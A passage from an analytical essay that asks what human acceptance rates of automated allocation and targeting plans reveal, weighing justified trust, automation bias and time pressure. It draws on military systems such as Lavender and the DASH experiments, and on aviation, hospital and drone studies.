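Israel's Fire Factory more closely resembles the planners in the experiments. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the software takes targets the military has already approved, calculates munition loads, assigns thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An Israeli military official told Bloomberg that human operators vet and approve the individual targets and the raid plans. This would be management by consent applied to real allocation plans, but Bloomberg did not report how often operators changed them. Even rare edits would lower the rate of unmodified acceptance for schedules this large. If operators left each of 1,000 assignments alone 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, only about 37% of schedules would be accepted unmodified.

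Lavender, by contrast, nominated targets. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that it listed 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza at one point, and that a second system, the Gospel, selected buildings and infrastructure. Analysts decided whether a nomination qualified as a target and passed it to a more senior intelligence officer, who could confirm the strike.

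In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Sources said that they spent about 20 seconds on a target Lavender had nominated before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

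These accounts conflict on what the analysts did. A record of how long each analyst spent on each name and how many names they rejected could settle part of the dispute, but it would not show how often anyone changed the aircraft or the bomb.

### Civil planning tools

In some civil tools, a person makes the plan and the software checks it. Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues, in *Evolving from Planning and Scheduling to Real-Time Operations Support*, describe SPIFe, a NASA toolkit for scheduling the activities of Mars landers and rovers. A planner arranges the next day's work from the competing requests of scientists and engineers. Taking a photograph, for instance, requires a rover to be stationary at a particular time of day and uses power and data storage. The software adds up the resources, flags broken rules and suggests fixes.

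SPIFe can connect to an automated planning engine, but Marquez and colleagues stress that it is not a highly automated system that generates the schedule itself. The unmodified acceptance rate is therefore undefined, because planners have no machine-made plan to approve. NASA could calculate how often planners adopt SPIFe's suggested fixes, but Marquez and colleagues don't report this figure. Planners also typically had hours or days to build and check a schedule, so SPIFe is weak evidence of how people treat a finished plan under time pressure.

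A simulation of air traffic control offers something closer to an acceptance rate. *Evaluation of an Arrival Coordinator Position in a Terminal Metering Environment*, by Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues, describes a 2013 NASA simulation of arrivals at Phoenix that tested an extended version of scheduling software US controllers already used. The software assigned each flight a runway and an arrival time, and froze the time once the flight came within a certain distance. A retired controller with 29 years' experience could then change the schedule. If he did nothing, the schedule stood, much as under management by exception.

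Kupfer and colleagues counted his changes over eight one-hour runs, which averaged 64 flights each. Aircraft landed towards the east in half the runs and towards the west in the rest.

| | East flow, four runs | West flow, four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, approximately | 256 | 256 |
| Changes to frozen times | 12 | 92 |
| Of these, side effects of rescheduling another flight | 0 | 15 |
| Share of flights with no such change, if each change affected a different flight | 95% | 64% |

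The last row is an estimate from the published totals. The true share could be higher because the controller may have changed some flights more than once. Even so, the same controller using the same software seems to have left far more of the schedule unchanged in one set of runs than in the other.

The difference came largely from the traffic. Only the west-flow runs included small aircraft from nearby airports, and the software had no routes for them, so it could not schedule them reliably. The controller took these flights out of the automatic schedule and moved others to make gaps. He delayed one flight by 30 seconds, which counts as one change, as a much longer delay would.

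The operator rated the planner's initial schedule 7 out of 7 as a workable starting point and gave his confidence in using the software the same rating. His edits mostly made up for something the software could not take into account. A low acceptance rate can therefore accompany a high opinion of the planner, at least in this one operator.

The acceptance rate here also depends on the unit counted. If each hour's schedule counts as one plan, the 12 east-flow changes mean that between zero and three of the four plans passed unmodified, a rate of 0% to 75%, although about 95% of the individual flights kept their times.

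### What a military log would have to record

Some of the data for a military acceptance rate may already exist. Manson told The Verge that defenders of Maven argue a database system lets headquarters audit the data and follow what operators are doing. But even a detailed log may lack the data needed to calculate the rate.

Suppose software detects 200 possible targets in a day and analysts confirm 150 of them. Lawyers and planners then remove 30 of those. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons for each of the remaining 120. The operator takes the top-ranked option for 84 targets and a lower-ranked one for 30, and sends 6 back. The commander then approves 111 of the 114 proposed strikes. These invented figures give three different acceptance rates.

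| Decision | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts confirm a detection | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Operator takes the top-ranked aircraft or weapon | 84 of 120 | 70% |
| Commander approves the strike | 111 of 114 | 97% |

Only the 70% measures unmodified acceptance of allocation plans. The 97% is high partly because other people had already removed or changed the proposals that they disliked. To keep these rates apart, a log would have to record:

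- every proposal as it appeared on the screen, including the full ranking and any proposals that expired
- whether the proposal was a nomination, a choice of weapon or a whole schedule
- who acted on it, in what role, and how long they had it open
- every change, including later changes made in other systems, such as those that produce air tasking orders
- whether the strike needed approval or would have gone ahead by default
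- what new information arrived between the proposal and the change

Rejected proposals are probably the easiest to lose, since a list of strikes leaves them out. Without them, every approval rate is 100%.

Conditional acceptance rates would also require judging whether each plan was sound. Probasco notes that Maven can store battle damage assessments, but these show what a weapon did to its target and may not reveal that the target was a mistake. Reviewers would need to reassess a sample of proposals with fuller information, preferably without knowing what the operator had decided. The sample should include rejected proposals, or the review would miss sound plans that operators turned down.

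The log would also need to record the source and age of the information on the operator's screen. Otherwise, reviewers couldn't tell whether the operator overlooked a warning or the warning never reached the screen. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 notes were outside the main targeting database, so a log of that database alone would have shown a military site with nothing to contradict it.

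## The case that high acceptance shows justified trust

A high acceptance rate could mean that the planner is good and the operator knows it. In the flood example, software can find a good allocation among the 2.2 billion possibilities in about a second, while a person could compare only a handful. An operator who swaps two aircraft because the map looks untidy will usually make the plan worse. On this view, a competent operator approves nearly every plan and makes changes only when they have information the planner lacks, such as that smoke has just closed one of the search areas.

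If most plans are sound, frequent edits may be a sign of poor oversight. Suppose 2 in every 100 plans are flawed. A perfect reviewer would change those two and accept the other 98, so an operator who edits 30 has changed at least 28 sound plans. Operators who ignored the replanning prompts had poorer results, which fits this view. But an operator who approves everything unread has a 100% acceptance rate, only two points above the perfect reviewer's.

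### When a check is worth its cost

Even a supervisor who could find every flaw might reasonably not look for them all, because checking takes time away from other work. A simple rule is to check a plan if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the plan is flawed, d is the chance that the check catches the flaw, L is the loss avoided by catching it and c is the cost of the check. With a 2% chance of a flaw, a 50% chance of catching it and a loss of 100 units, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1. The check is worth at most 1 unit. If a unit is a minute of search time, an operator who spends three minutes checking each plan loses two minutes per plan on average.

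*Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out an older version of this reasoning, for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It also counts false alarms, which matter here because an operator can make a sound plan worse by changing it. Suppose that checking leads the operator to change 3% of sound plans, at a loss of 20 units each. The average loss is about 0.59 units per plan (0.98 × 0.03 × 20), which reduces the benefit of checking from 1 unit to 0.41. If the operator wrongly changed just over 5% of sound plans, checking would do more harm than good even if it took no time.

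A quick look can also be better than a thorough review. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of handing work to AI, assumes that a little checking catches the obvious errors and that deeper checking, such as redoing the calculation, takes increasing effort. Suppose a quick look takes effort worth 0.2 units and catches 30% of flaws, while a full review takes 1.5 units and catches 90%. With the same 2% flaw rate and loss of 100 units per missed flaw, the quick look has a net gain of 0.4 units per plan and the full review 0.3. An operator would then be right to take only a quick look, and would accept about 99.4% of plans unchanged.

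*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives figures for a case in which a brief check would have saved more time than a full one. The reviewer was a language model, not a person, and it checked drafts written by another model. Each lookup took 3 minutes, a missed error wasted 10 hours, and nine lookups covered every line. A full check therefore saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes out of 600). One lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts. At an error rate of 5%, a single lookup would have saved a net average of 6.6 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for a full check. The reviewer still checked every line in 54% of cases at that error rate.

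A sensible supervisor would check the facts and limits behind a plan and mostly take the optimisation on trust. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using when checking its output takes much less work than producing it, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Allocation plans involve both kinds of check. An operator can quickly confirm that aircraft 4 has enough fuel for its tasks, but confirming that no better plan exists means solving the whole problem again, which is the job the operator gave to the software.

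### When a flawed plan could kill someone

The possibility of an unlawful killing changes the sum. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 would cause one, that a check has a 50% chance of catching it, and that the loss is 1,000,000 units instead of 100:

0.0001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 50

The check is now worth up to 50 units, although this flaw is 200 times rarer than the ordinary one. That value depends heavily on the loss figure, which nobody can measure. If the loss were 10 million units, the check would be worth 500. Many people would refuse to put any figure on the loss, and the law does not require commanders to. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilian. What is feasible depends on circumstances, but the word is hard to read as permission to skip an available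 check because mistakes are rare.

Who bears the loss from a bad plan also matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who intends to be careful. Checking a plan takes the operator's time and effort immediately, while people on the ground bear most of the loss if a strike goes wrong. Approving a plan at a glance could therefore be rational for the operator without being justified for anyone else.

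Even when an error would be terrible, a check is worth little if the operator is unlikely to catch it. If the screen shows only aircraft, weapons and times, an operator has almost no chance of noticing that a target is a school. If the chance of such an error and the chance of noticing it are both 1 in 10,000, a check that could prevent a loss of 1,000,000 units is worth only 0.01 units. More time on the same screen would barely help. Someone with access to the relevant information has to check the target, and in the Minab case that information included notes stored outside the main targeting database.

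The rule also assumes that somebody knows how often plans are flawed. If reviewers examine 150 similar plans and find no flaws, they can be about 95% confident that the flaw rate is below 2%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need to find no flaws in about 30,000. Approvals from operators who already trusted the planner can't replace those reviews, because they might have approved flawed plans too. Justified trust in a planner for lethal tasks therefore needs far more evidence than an ordinary record of good service is likely to provide.

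### Good and bad advice on a labour ward

Some of the clearest evidence that people can accept good allocation advice and refuse bad advice comes from a hospital simulation. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, asked 24 doctors and nurses to act as the resource nurse on a labour ward, assigning nurses to patients and patients to rooms. Each participant did four ten-minute runs, two with advice from a small robot and two with advice from a computer. Both the robot and the computer gave good advice in one run and bad advice in the other, without telling the participant which was which.

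The software had learned from more than 3,000 decisions by seven other resource nurses. It compared possible assignments in pairs and predicted which one a nurse would prefer. Good advice was the assignment that won the most comparisons, and bad advice was the one that won the fewest, sometimes after impossible assignments had been filtered out.

| Source of advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
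|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |
| Both | 364 of 411 (88.6%) | 47 of 418 (11.2%) |

The last row adds up the published counts. The paper swaps its labels for the two types of error in places, but the counts are clear.

Participants accepted about half of the advice, because about half of it was bad. If only 2% had been bad and they had behaved the same way, they would have accepted about 87%. So a fairly high overall acceptance rate could come from people who refuse nearly nine in ten bad recommendations. But participants might become less watchful if bad advice were that rare, and this experiment didn't test that.

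The clinicians also responded quickly, on average 2.0 seconds after the spoken advice ended when it was good and 2.4 seconds when it was bad. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They could think while listening and already knew the state of the simulated ward, so they may have considered the advice even when they approved it in two seconds.

The task was easier than reviewing a full allocation plan. Participants judged one assignment at a time and could only accept or reject it. Some of the bad advice was plainly impossible, such as putting a patient in an occupied room. Participants also made more mistakes when the quality of the advice changed. When the advice came from the computer, those who had received good advice for two runs accepted 17.6% of the bad advice in the third, compared with 6.7% in the second run for those who had received bad advice from the start.

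Gombolay and colleagues themselves caution that a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the advice is good. Their software imitated experienced nurses, so other clinicians had an obvious reason to agree with it. Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance in Multi-Agent Task*, describe an aid for assigning search-and-rescue tasks. When their model estimates that the operator isn't relying on the aid, the aid suggests the task it predicts the operator would choose anyway. This is meant to build reliance so that the operator will accept better suggestions later. They tested it only on simulated operators, but an aid like this could raise the acceptance rate by suggesting what people already planned to do.

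### Machine-made and human-made plans in the DASH experiments

The argument for rarely editing plans also requires the plans to be good. The US Air Force has compared machine-made and human-made plans in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's statement that in the first experiment, held in 2025, AI made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did.

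DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, is the most relevant experiment because its task was to match weapons to targets. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times as high. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software was as accurate as humans. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. These accounts could both be true, since people make bad plans too. The department's article gives a figure for only one tool. It says that 70% of that tool's recommendations were valid and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

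Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, that 97% of the best tool's plans in DASH 3, in September 2025, were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

That comparison is between the best tool and people working in unfavourable conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was a relatively junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all the briefing data so that its software could use them. None of the six companies'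 tools was ready for operational use.

Even if the figures are accurate, the right acceptance rate depends on the tool. A reviewer who rejected every invalid plan and accepted the rest would accept 97% of the DASH 3 tool's plans. With the DASH 2 tool whose plans were valid 70% of the time, an operator who accepted 95 plans in 100 would have approved at least 25 invalid ones. Checking is also more valuable when the tool is less reliable. If checking catches half the flawed plans and each flawed plan causes a loss of 100 units, it prevents an average loss of 1.5 units per plan with the DASH 3 tool and 15 with the DASH 2 tool.

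The published DASH accounts don't report how often operators approved plans unchanged. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH 3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which sounds more like editing than unchanged approval. Later experiments haven't yet supplied the missing figure. In May 2026, the Air Force combined several tools in a larger exercise called MASH. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. But DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reports that data analysis was still under way and gives no validity rate. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest DASH* (2026), on a further experiment in July, gives no comparison figures.

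### When operators improve on the planner

The results of the OPS-USERS experiment suggest that accepting every plan is poor supervision. Cummings and colleagues compared nine operators who worked with the planner to an operator who accepted every proposal. The nine changed about 30% of the proposed schedules and found up to 50% more targets. They also searched up to 30% more ground, although this advantage disappeared when prompts came every 120 seconds.

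Operators improved only the search for targets. They made no measurable difference to tracking targets already found, which requires fast and precise calculation. The software tracked these targets 79% to 99% of the time. Operators also did not significantly change the number of hostile targets destroyed. A person still had to approve each weapon launch, but the software could position the armed aircraft by following clear rules. In tracking and destroying targets, an operator who left the schedule alone seems to have lost little.

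Defenders of high acceptance can reply that the operators helped by guiding the planner rather than by correcting its schedules. When a vehicle had spare time to search, the software planned its path only four waypoints ahead, because longer paths took too much computation. This could leave distant areas unsearched. Operators could make up for this by creating search tasks in those areas, but an acceptance rate does not record that contribution.

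The reply is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The obedient operator neither edited schedules nor created search tasks, so the extra targets could have come from either activity. Separating the two effects would require a group of operators who created search tasks but accepted every schedule. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The nine, whom Cummings and colleagues selected after the experiment, were among its best performers, so a more typical group might have outperformed the obedient operator by less.

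## The case that high acceptance shows automation bias

Many operators may do less well than the nine who improved on the planner's schedules. On the automation-bias view, seeing a plan on the screen makes people stop looking for alternatives, or look only briefly, and approve flawed plans that they would never have made themselves. A high acceptance rate would then mostly show that operators saw the software's plan before making their own.

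Evidence of automation bias has to show that the proposal makes operators worse at the job than they would have been without it. Their approval of some bad plans isn't enough, because people who plan by hand also make mistakes. The most useful experiments therefore compare people who are given a proposal with people who aren't.

### Four ways a proposal could mislead

*Anchoring* is the tendency to judge everything by reference to the first option seen. Suppose the flood planner proposes a plan and the operator looks for improvements by changing one assignment at a time. Each of the twelve tasks could go to any of five other aircraft, which gives 60 alternatives. Changing two assignments at once gives another 1,650. An operator who checked all of these would have seen only plans close to the proposal, and less than a millionth of the 2.2 billion possible plans. In *Brittleness in the design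 of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) tested 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers and concluded that an early suggestion from the computer can influence both how people read the situation and how they judge the alternatives.

A proposal can also reduce how much information an operator looks up. To build the flood plan by hand, an operator has to look up how much fuel each aircraft has and where the smoke is, but the operator can approve a finished plan without checking either.

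Responsibility may also seem to be shared. Designers can't anticipate every situation, and according to Smith and colleagues, they usually keep a person in the loop as a safeguard. If the operator and the designers each assume that the other has handled the unusual cases, nobody handles them. One pilot in the flight-planning experiment described below said approvingly that using the software was "like delegating responsibility".

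Trust can also grow over a long run of correct advice and then sustain itself. Suppose 2% of plans are flawed and a check catches half of the flaws. An operator who checks every plan finds a flaw in about 1 plan in 100. One who has come to trust the planner and checks only every tenth plan finds a flaw about once in 1,000 plans. The planner then looks ten times better to the operator, although it has not improved, and the operator may check even less. In the labour-ward experiment, participants accepted more of the computer's bad advice after two runs of good advice, which hints at this effect.

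### Thirty pilots and a poor route through Texas

The most detailed evidence comes from flight planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a simulated aircraft around bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each used one of three versions of the software, with ten pilots per version:

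- With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- With the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. Those with the automatic version were told they could accept the computer's route, keep the original one or develop their own. Planning a route for one aircraft is simpler than allocating tasks among several, but the pilots faced a similar choice. The table compares the sketching and automatic versions.

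| Case and choice | Chose it, sketching | Chose it, automatic | Worked out routes in more than one direction, sketching | Worked out routes in more than one direction, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the computer's route north of the storm (reasonable) | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2: north of the storm, as the computer suggested (efficient) | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
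| 3: the computer's eastern route (poor) | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4: north of the storm, as the computer suggested (slightly shorter) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north, but the computer's route passed close to the storm as it turned back towards the destination. Six of the ten sketching pilots chose to stay further away. They had to draw the route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the two options divided and could see how near the storm would be if the forecast was slightly wrong. Most pilots with a computer suggestion looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Half of those with the automatic version never displayed the airways the aircraft could follow, whereas all ten sketching pilots did.

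The computer's route was reasonable in this case, so accepting it was not a mistake. But the suggestion clearly affected what pilots chose, and the difference between the versions was statistically significant (p < 0.004). Layton and colleagues had not expected this difference here, and they admit that when designing the case they failed to consider how forecast uncertainty might affect the sketching pilots.

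The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The software treated the forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. One of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, as did three of the ten who could request suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment".

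That ratio compares four pilots with one. If five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route regardless of the automatic suggestion, a split of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 would still occur about 30% of the time. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that suggestions change people's choices, but much weaker evidence that they lead people to choose bad plans.

In the third case, too, people kept looking at alternatives. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them drew up a western route and rejected it only because it would meet moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then went back to the computer's route without examining the storms beside it as closely. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

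Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for this. The pilots compared the options unequally. They searched an alternative for faults and, if it failed, accepted the computer's proposal by default. An operator of the flood planner could do the same by trying a "what if" query, finding one weakness in the result and approving the original plan. The log would show that the operator considered an alternative, but not whether they looked for faults in the original plan.

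### Weapons, targets and the veto box

A later experiment came closer to allocation. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 participants paired friendly units with enemy targets. Sometimes the software only organised the information they needed, and at other times it recommended what to do, in one of three forms. Both kinds of automation, when reliable, made participants faster than they were by hand.

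At the higher of two levels of software reliability, bad recommendations reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more than bad information did. At the lower level, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. This fits the anchoring account, because a recommendation gives people an answer to approve, while organised information leaves them to work one out. The result also suggests that a fairly reliable planner can mislead people more when it fails than a less reliable one does.

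The fear in military settings is that people will defer to software when the stakes are highest. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that users of automated nuclear warning or command systems could surrender their judgement to the system in a crisis. Writers on automation bias often cite the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

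Cummings and Mitchell found signs of bias in their experiment with four simulated aircraft. Twelve people with experience of drones, the military or flying took part, three at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, operators had a table of times and targets, and they armed and fired the weapons themselves. The highest level was the management-by-exception condition with the veto box. Each operator did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

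A chat message sometimes cancelled a target, and an operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy that target by mistake. The 12 operators made this mistake seven times in the busier sessions, out of at most 36 chances, and once in the quieter ones, out of at most 24.

Operators at the highest level of automation made more of these errors than those at the two middle levels, although they did best on questions about the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that these operators were content to let the software fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. If so, they understood the situation fairly well but did not use that knowledge to question the software.

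However, the evidence for that interpretation is weak. The difference in errors between the levels was not statistically significant, and each level had only three operators. The operators who fired by hand also made more of these errors than the middle groups, even though they had no automatic firing to defer to. Seven of the eight errors occurred in the busier sessions, so a shortage of time or attention explains the results at least as well as bias does.

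### When the drone sees a person who isn't there

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied how people respond when software explains its decisions, which might be expected to reduce these errors. They made five videos, each about 90 seconds long, of a search by several drones. The drones acted on their own, and the screen showed what they had detected and how they were responding. Seventy-eight online workers each watched one video, and seven people with experience of drones, including pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five.

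In one video, a drone misidentified an object on the ground as a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts accepted the drone's action and believed that someone was there. In another video, one drone correctly detected a person while a second reported mist that wasn't there. All seven experts confirmed the person, but only two noticed that the mist report was wrong.

The online workers also did worse when the drone was wrong. On average, they answered 23% of questions about the mission correctly when the drone mistook the object for a person, and 62.5% for a video in which a drone correctly detected mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse.

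Their experiment can't establish that, because every video included an explanation, so no participants saw the same mistake without one. The two videos also differed in difficulty. Of the 15 comments from online workers about having trouble recognising objects in the drones' cameras, 10 were about the video with the false person. Some participants may have accepted the drone's claim because they couldn't make out the object, not because they trusted the drone too much.

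About 81% of the online workers who saw that video said they had checked the camera feed or wanted to. As with the pilots in Texas, many of those who accepted the mistake had probably tried to check. Being told that a drone has found a person may affect what people see in a blurred image, just as seeing a proposed route may affect how they judge a storm. But the participants were watching recordings and could not stop the drone, so they may also have looked less carefully than they would on a real search.

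### Whether officers do the same with current AI

Recent military experiments have not settled whether the older results apply to current tools. The DASH experiments were well suited to testing this, but the published accounts don't include how often staff approved the tools' invalid plans. After the Minab strike, officials reportedly said that some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven. This fits the older findings, but without a comparison group it doesn't show whether the same staff would have caught the error when working by hand.

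An experiment with officers could answer the question by copying the flight-planning design. One group would plan alone and another would receive AI proposals, some deliberately flawed. Each group would need more than ten officers. If the true rates of choosing a poor plan were 10% and 40%, as in the Texas case, about 32 officers per group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

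### When following bad advice makes sense

Critics of the automation-bias account argue that people who accept a wrong recommendation may have made the best decision available to them. Someone who sensibly relies on a planning system that is nearly always right will still sometimes accept a wrong plan. Calling the acceptance biased only in those cases would judge the decision by its outcome.

The argument can hold even if the operator has doubts about the plan. Suppose 2% of plans are flawed, and the operator has doubts about half of the flawed plans and 3% of the sound ones. The chance that a plan is flawed, given that the operator doubts it, is

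(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.25

Three out of four doubted plans are therefore sound. If rejecting a sound plan does as much harm as approving a flawed one, the operator should approve a doubted plan. Rejecting it makes sense only if approving a flawed plan would do more than three times as much harm. If the planner were wrong 20% of the time, a doubted plan would have about an 81% chance of being flawed, and the operator should usually reject it. Misuse therefore doesn't prove bias unless one also knows how reliable the planner is and what the operator knew about it.

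The comparison with unaided planners answers part of this criticism. The sketching pilots in the Texas case had the same weather data and similar experience, and nine of the ten avoided the eastern route, so the information needed to reject it was on the screen. The pilots with the automatic version also had little reason to assume that the computer was right. Apart from their training, they had seen only two earlier suggestions, both reasonable, so long experience of a reliable planner can't explain why four of them accepted the third.

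But the comparison also has to include the cases where the computer helped. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south, into headwinds, and three of them had not checked the winds. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. All ten pilots with the automatic version took the better northern route. Even in Texas, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

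As a rough calculation, suppose automatic suggestions prevent four in ten poor choices when the suggestion is good, as in the second case, and add three in ten when it is bad, as in the third. If 2% of suggestions are bad, automatic suggestions do more harm than good only if a poor choice in the third case is more than about 65 times as harmful as one in the second. If 20% are bad, the threshold falls to about five times. Both thresholds rest on results from groups of ten pilots, so they show only how much the answer depends on the planner's reliability and the severity of its worst errors. Flying between two severe storms is far more dangerous than spending a few extra minutes in the air, so a threshold of five seems easy to pass.

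The critics could therefore be right that following the planner is sensible overall, and its suggestions could still make people worse at catching its mistakes. The overall result matters most to someone deciding whether to use the planner, but someone who relies on the operator as a safeguard needs to know what happens when the plan is bad. Even in the Texas case, six of the ten pilots with an automatic suggestion rejected the poor route.

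## The case that high acceptance shows lack of time

The pilots in the Texas case had time to draw a western route before they settled for the eastern one, but an operator who gets a new twelve-assignment plan every 30 seconds may not have time to read it. The third explanation for a high acceptance rate is that operators approve plans because they don't have time to check them. If so, the rate reflects the schedule and the staffing rather than the operators' attitude, and training against automation bias won't change it.

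### How much of a plan an operator can check

Suppose an operator needs 8 seconds to check one assignment, which means finding the aircraft and the task on the map and comparing distance and fuel. Checking a plan of twelve assignments then takes 96 seconds. If a new plan arrives every 30 seconds, the operator can check at most 3.75 assignments, or 31% of each plan. With 120 seconds between plans, the operator can check all twelve and has 24 seconds left.

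This assumes that the operator has nothing else to do. If plans arrive every T seconds, each has n assignments, each check takes s seconds and the operator has a share f of the time free for checking, the share of the plan that the operator can check is at most

f × T / (n × s)

up to a limit of 100%. In the missions that Clare studied, operators were busy about 60% of the time at the start and about 30% at the end. The table applies those figures to the three OPS-USERS prompt intervals, treating all of the busy time as other work.

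| Time between plans | Nothing else to do | Busy 30% of the time | Busy 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 31% | 22% | 13% |
| 45 seconds | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 88% | 50% |

The time available for each plan also affects the acceptance rate. Suppose that 20 plans in 100 contain one faulty assignment each. The operator has no other work, checks assignments at random, corrects every fault found and approves everything else. With 120 seconds per plan, the operator can check every assignment and edits all 20 faulty plans, for an acceptance rate of 80%. With 30 seconds, the same operator using the same planner finds only about six of the faults, and the rate rises to 94%. If four operators divided each plan between them, they could check all of it in 30 seconds, and the rate would fall back to 80%.

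Training can't fit 96 seconds of checking into 30 seconds, but it could teach operators which flights to check first. If the faults always fell among the four longest flights, an operator who started with those would catch about 94% of the faults even at the fastest tempo. The claim that training makes no difference is therefore too strong, at least where faults follow a pattern.

The figure of 8 seconds per assignment is also only an assumption. Clinicians in the labour-ward experiment answered about two seconds after hearing advice on a single assignment, and at that speed an operator could check all twelve in 24 seconds. At 25 seconds each, twelve would take five minutes. A screen that highlights changes could also shorten the check. If a new plan alters only three assignments, the operator can check those three in 24 seconds at 8 seconds each, though a change to one task can leave an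 aircraft short of fuel for another.

A larger gap in the argument is that lack of time explains approval only if approving is the easiest way to move on. Under management by consent, an operator with no time to check a plan can let it lapse instead, which lowers the acceptance rate if lapsed plans count. Approving might be easiest because the plan will run anyway, the aircraft have no other plan to follow, or a commander is waiting for an answer. If none of these applies, an operator who approves an unread plan must also think it is probably better than the current one, and that belief could be justified trust or automation bias.

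### Deadlines for vehicles, missiles and routes

Tatasciore and Loft ran the experiment most similar to approving an allocation plan, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants assigned an uninhabited vehicle to each mission by accepting or rejecting the software's advice. They had 25 seconds under low time pressure and 12 seconds under high. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload.

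A fall in accuracy could mean that people accept more wrong recommendations, reject more right ones, or both. Suppose that 75 of 100 recommendations are right, and that people with plenty of time accept 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. They make 90 correct decisions and have an acceptance rate of 75%. If time pressure leads them to accept ten more wrong recommendations, the acceptance rate rises to 85%. If it leads them to reject ten more right ones, the rate falls to 65%. They make 80 correct decisions in both cases. The time-pressure view predicts the rise in acceptance, but lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether acceptance rose or fell.

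A more transparent display improved accuracy in this experiment but did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) review this result and add that the more transparent display helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. People therefore still need time when the display is more transparent, perhaps partly to read it.

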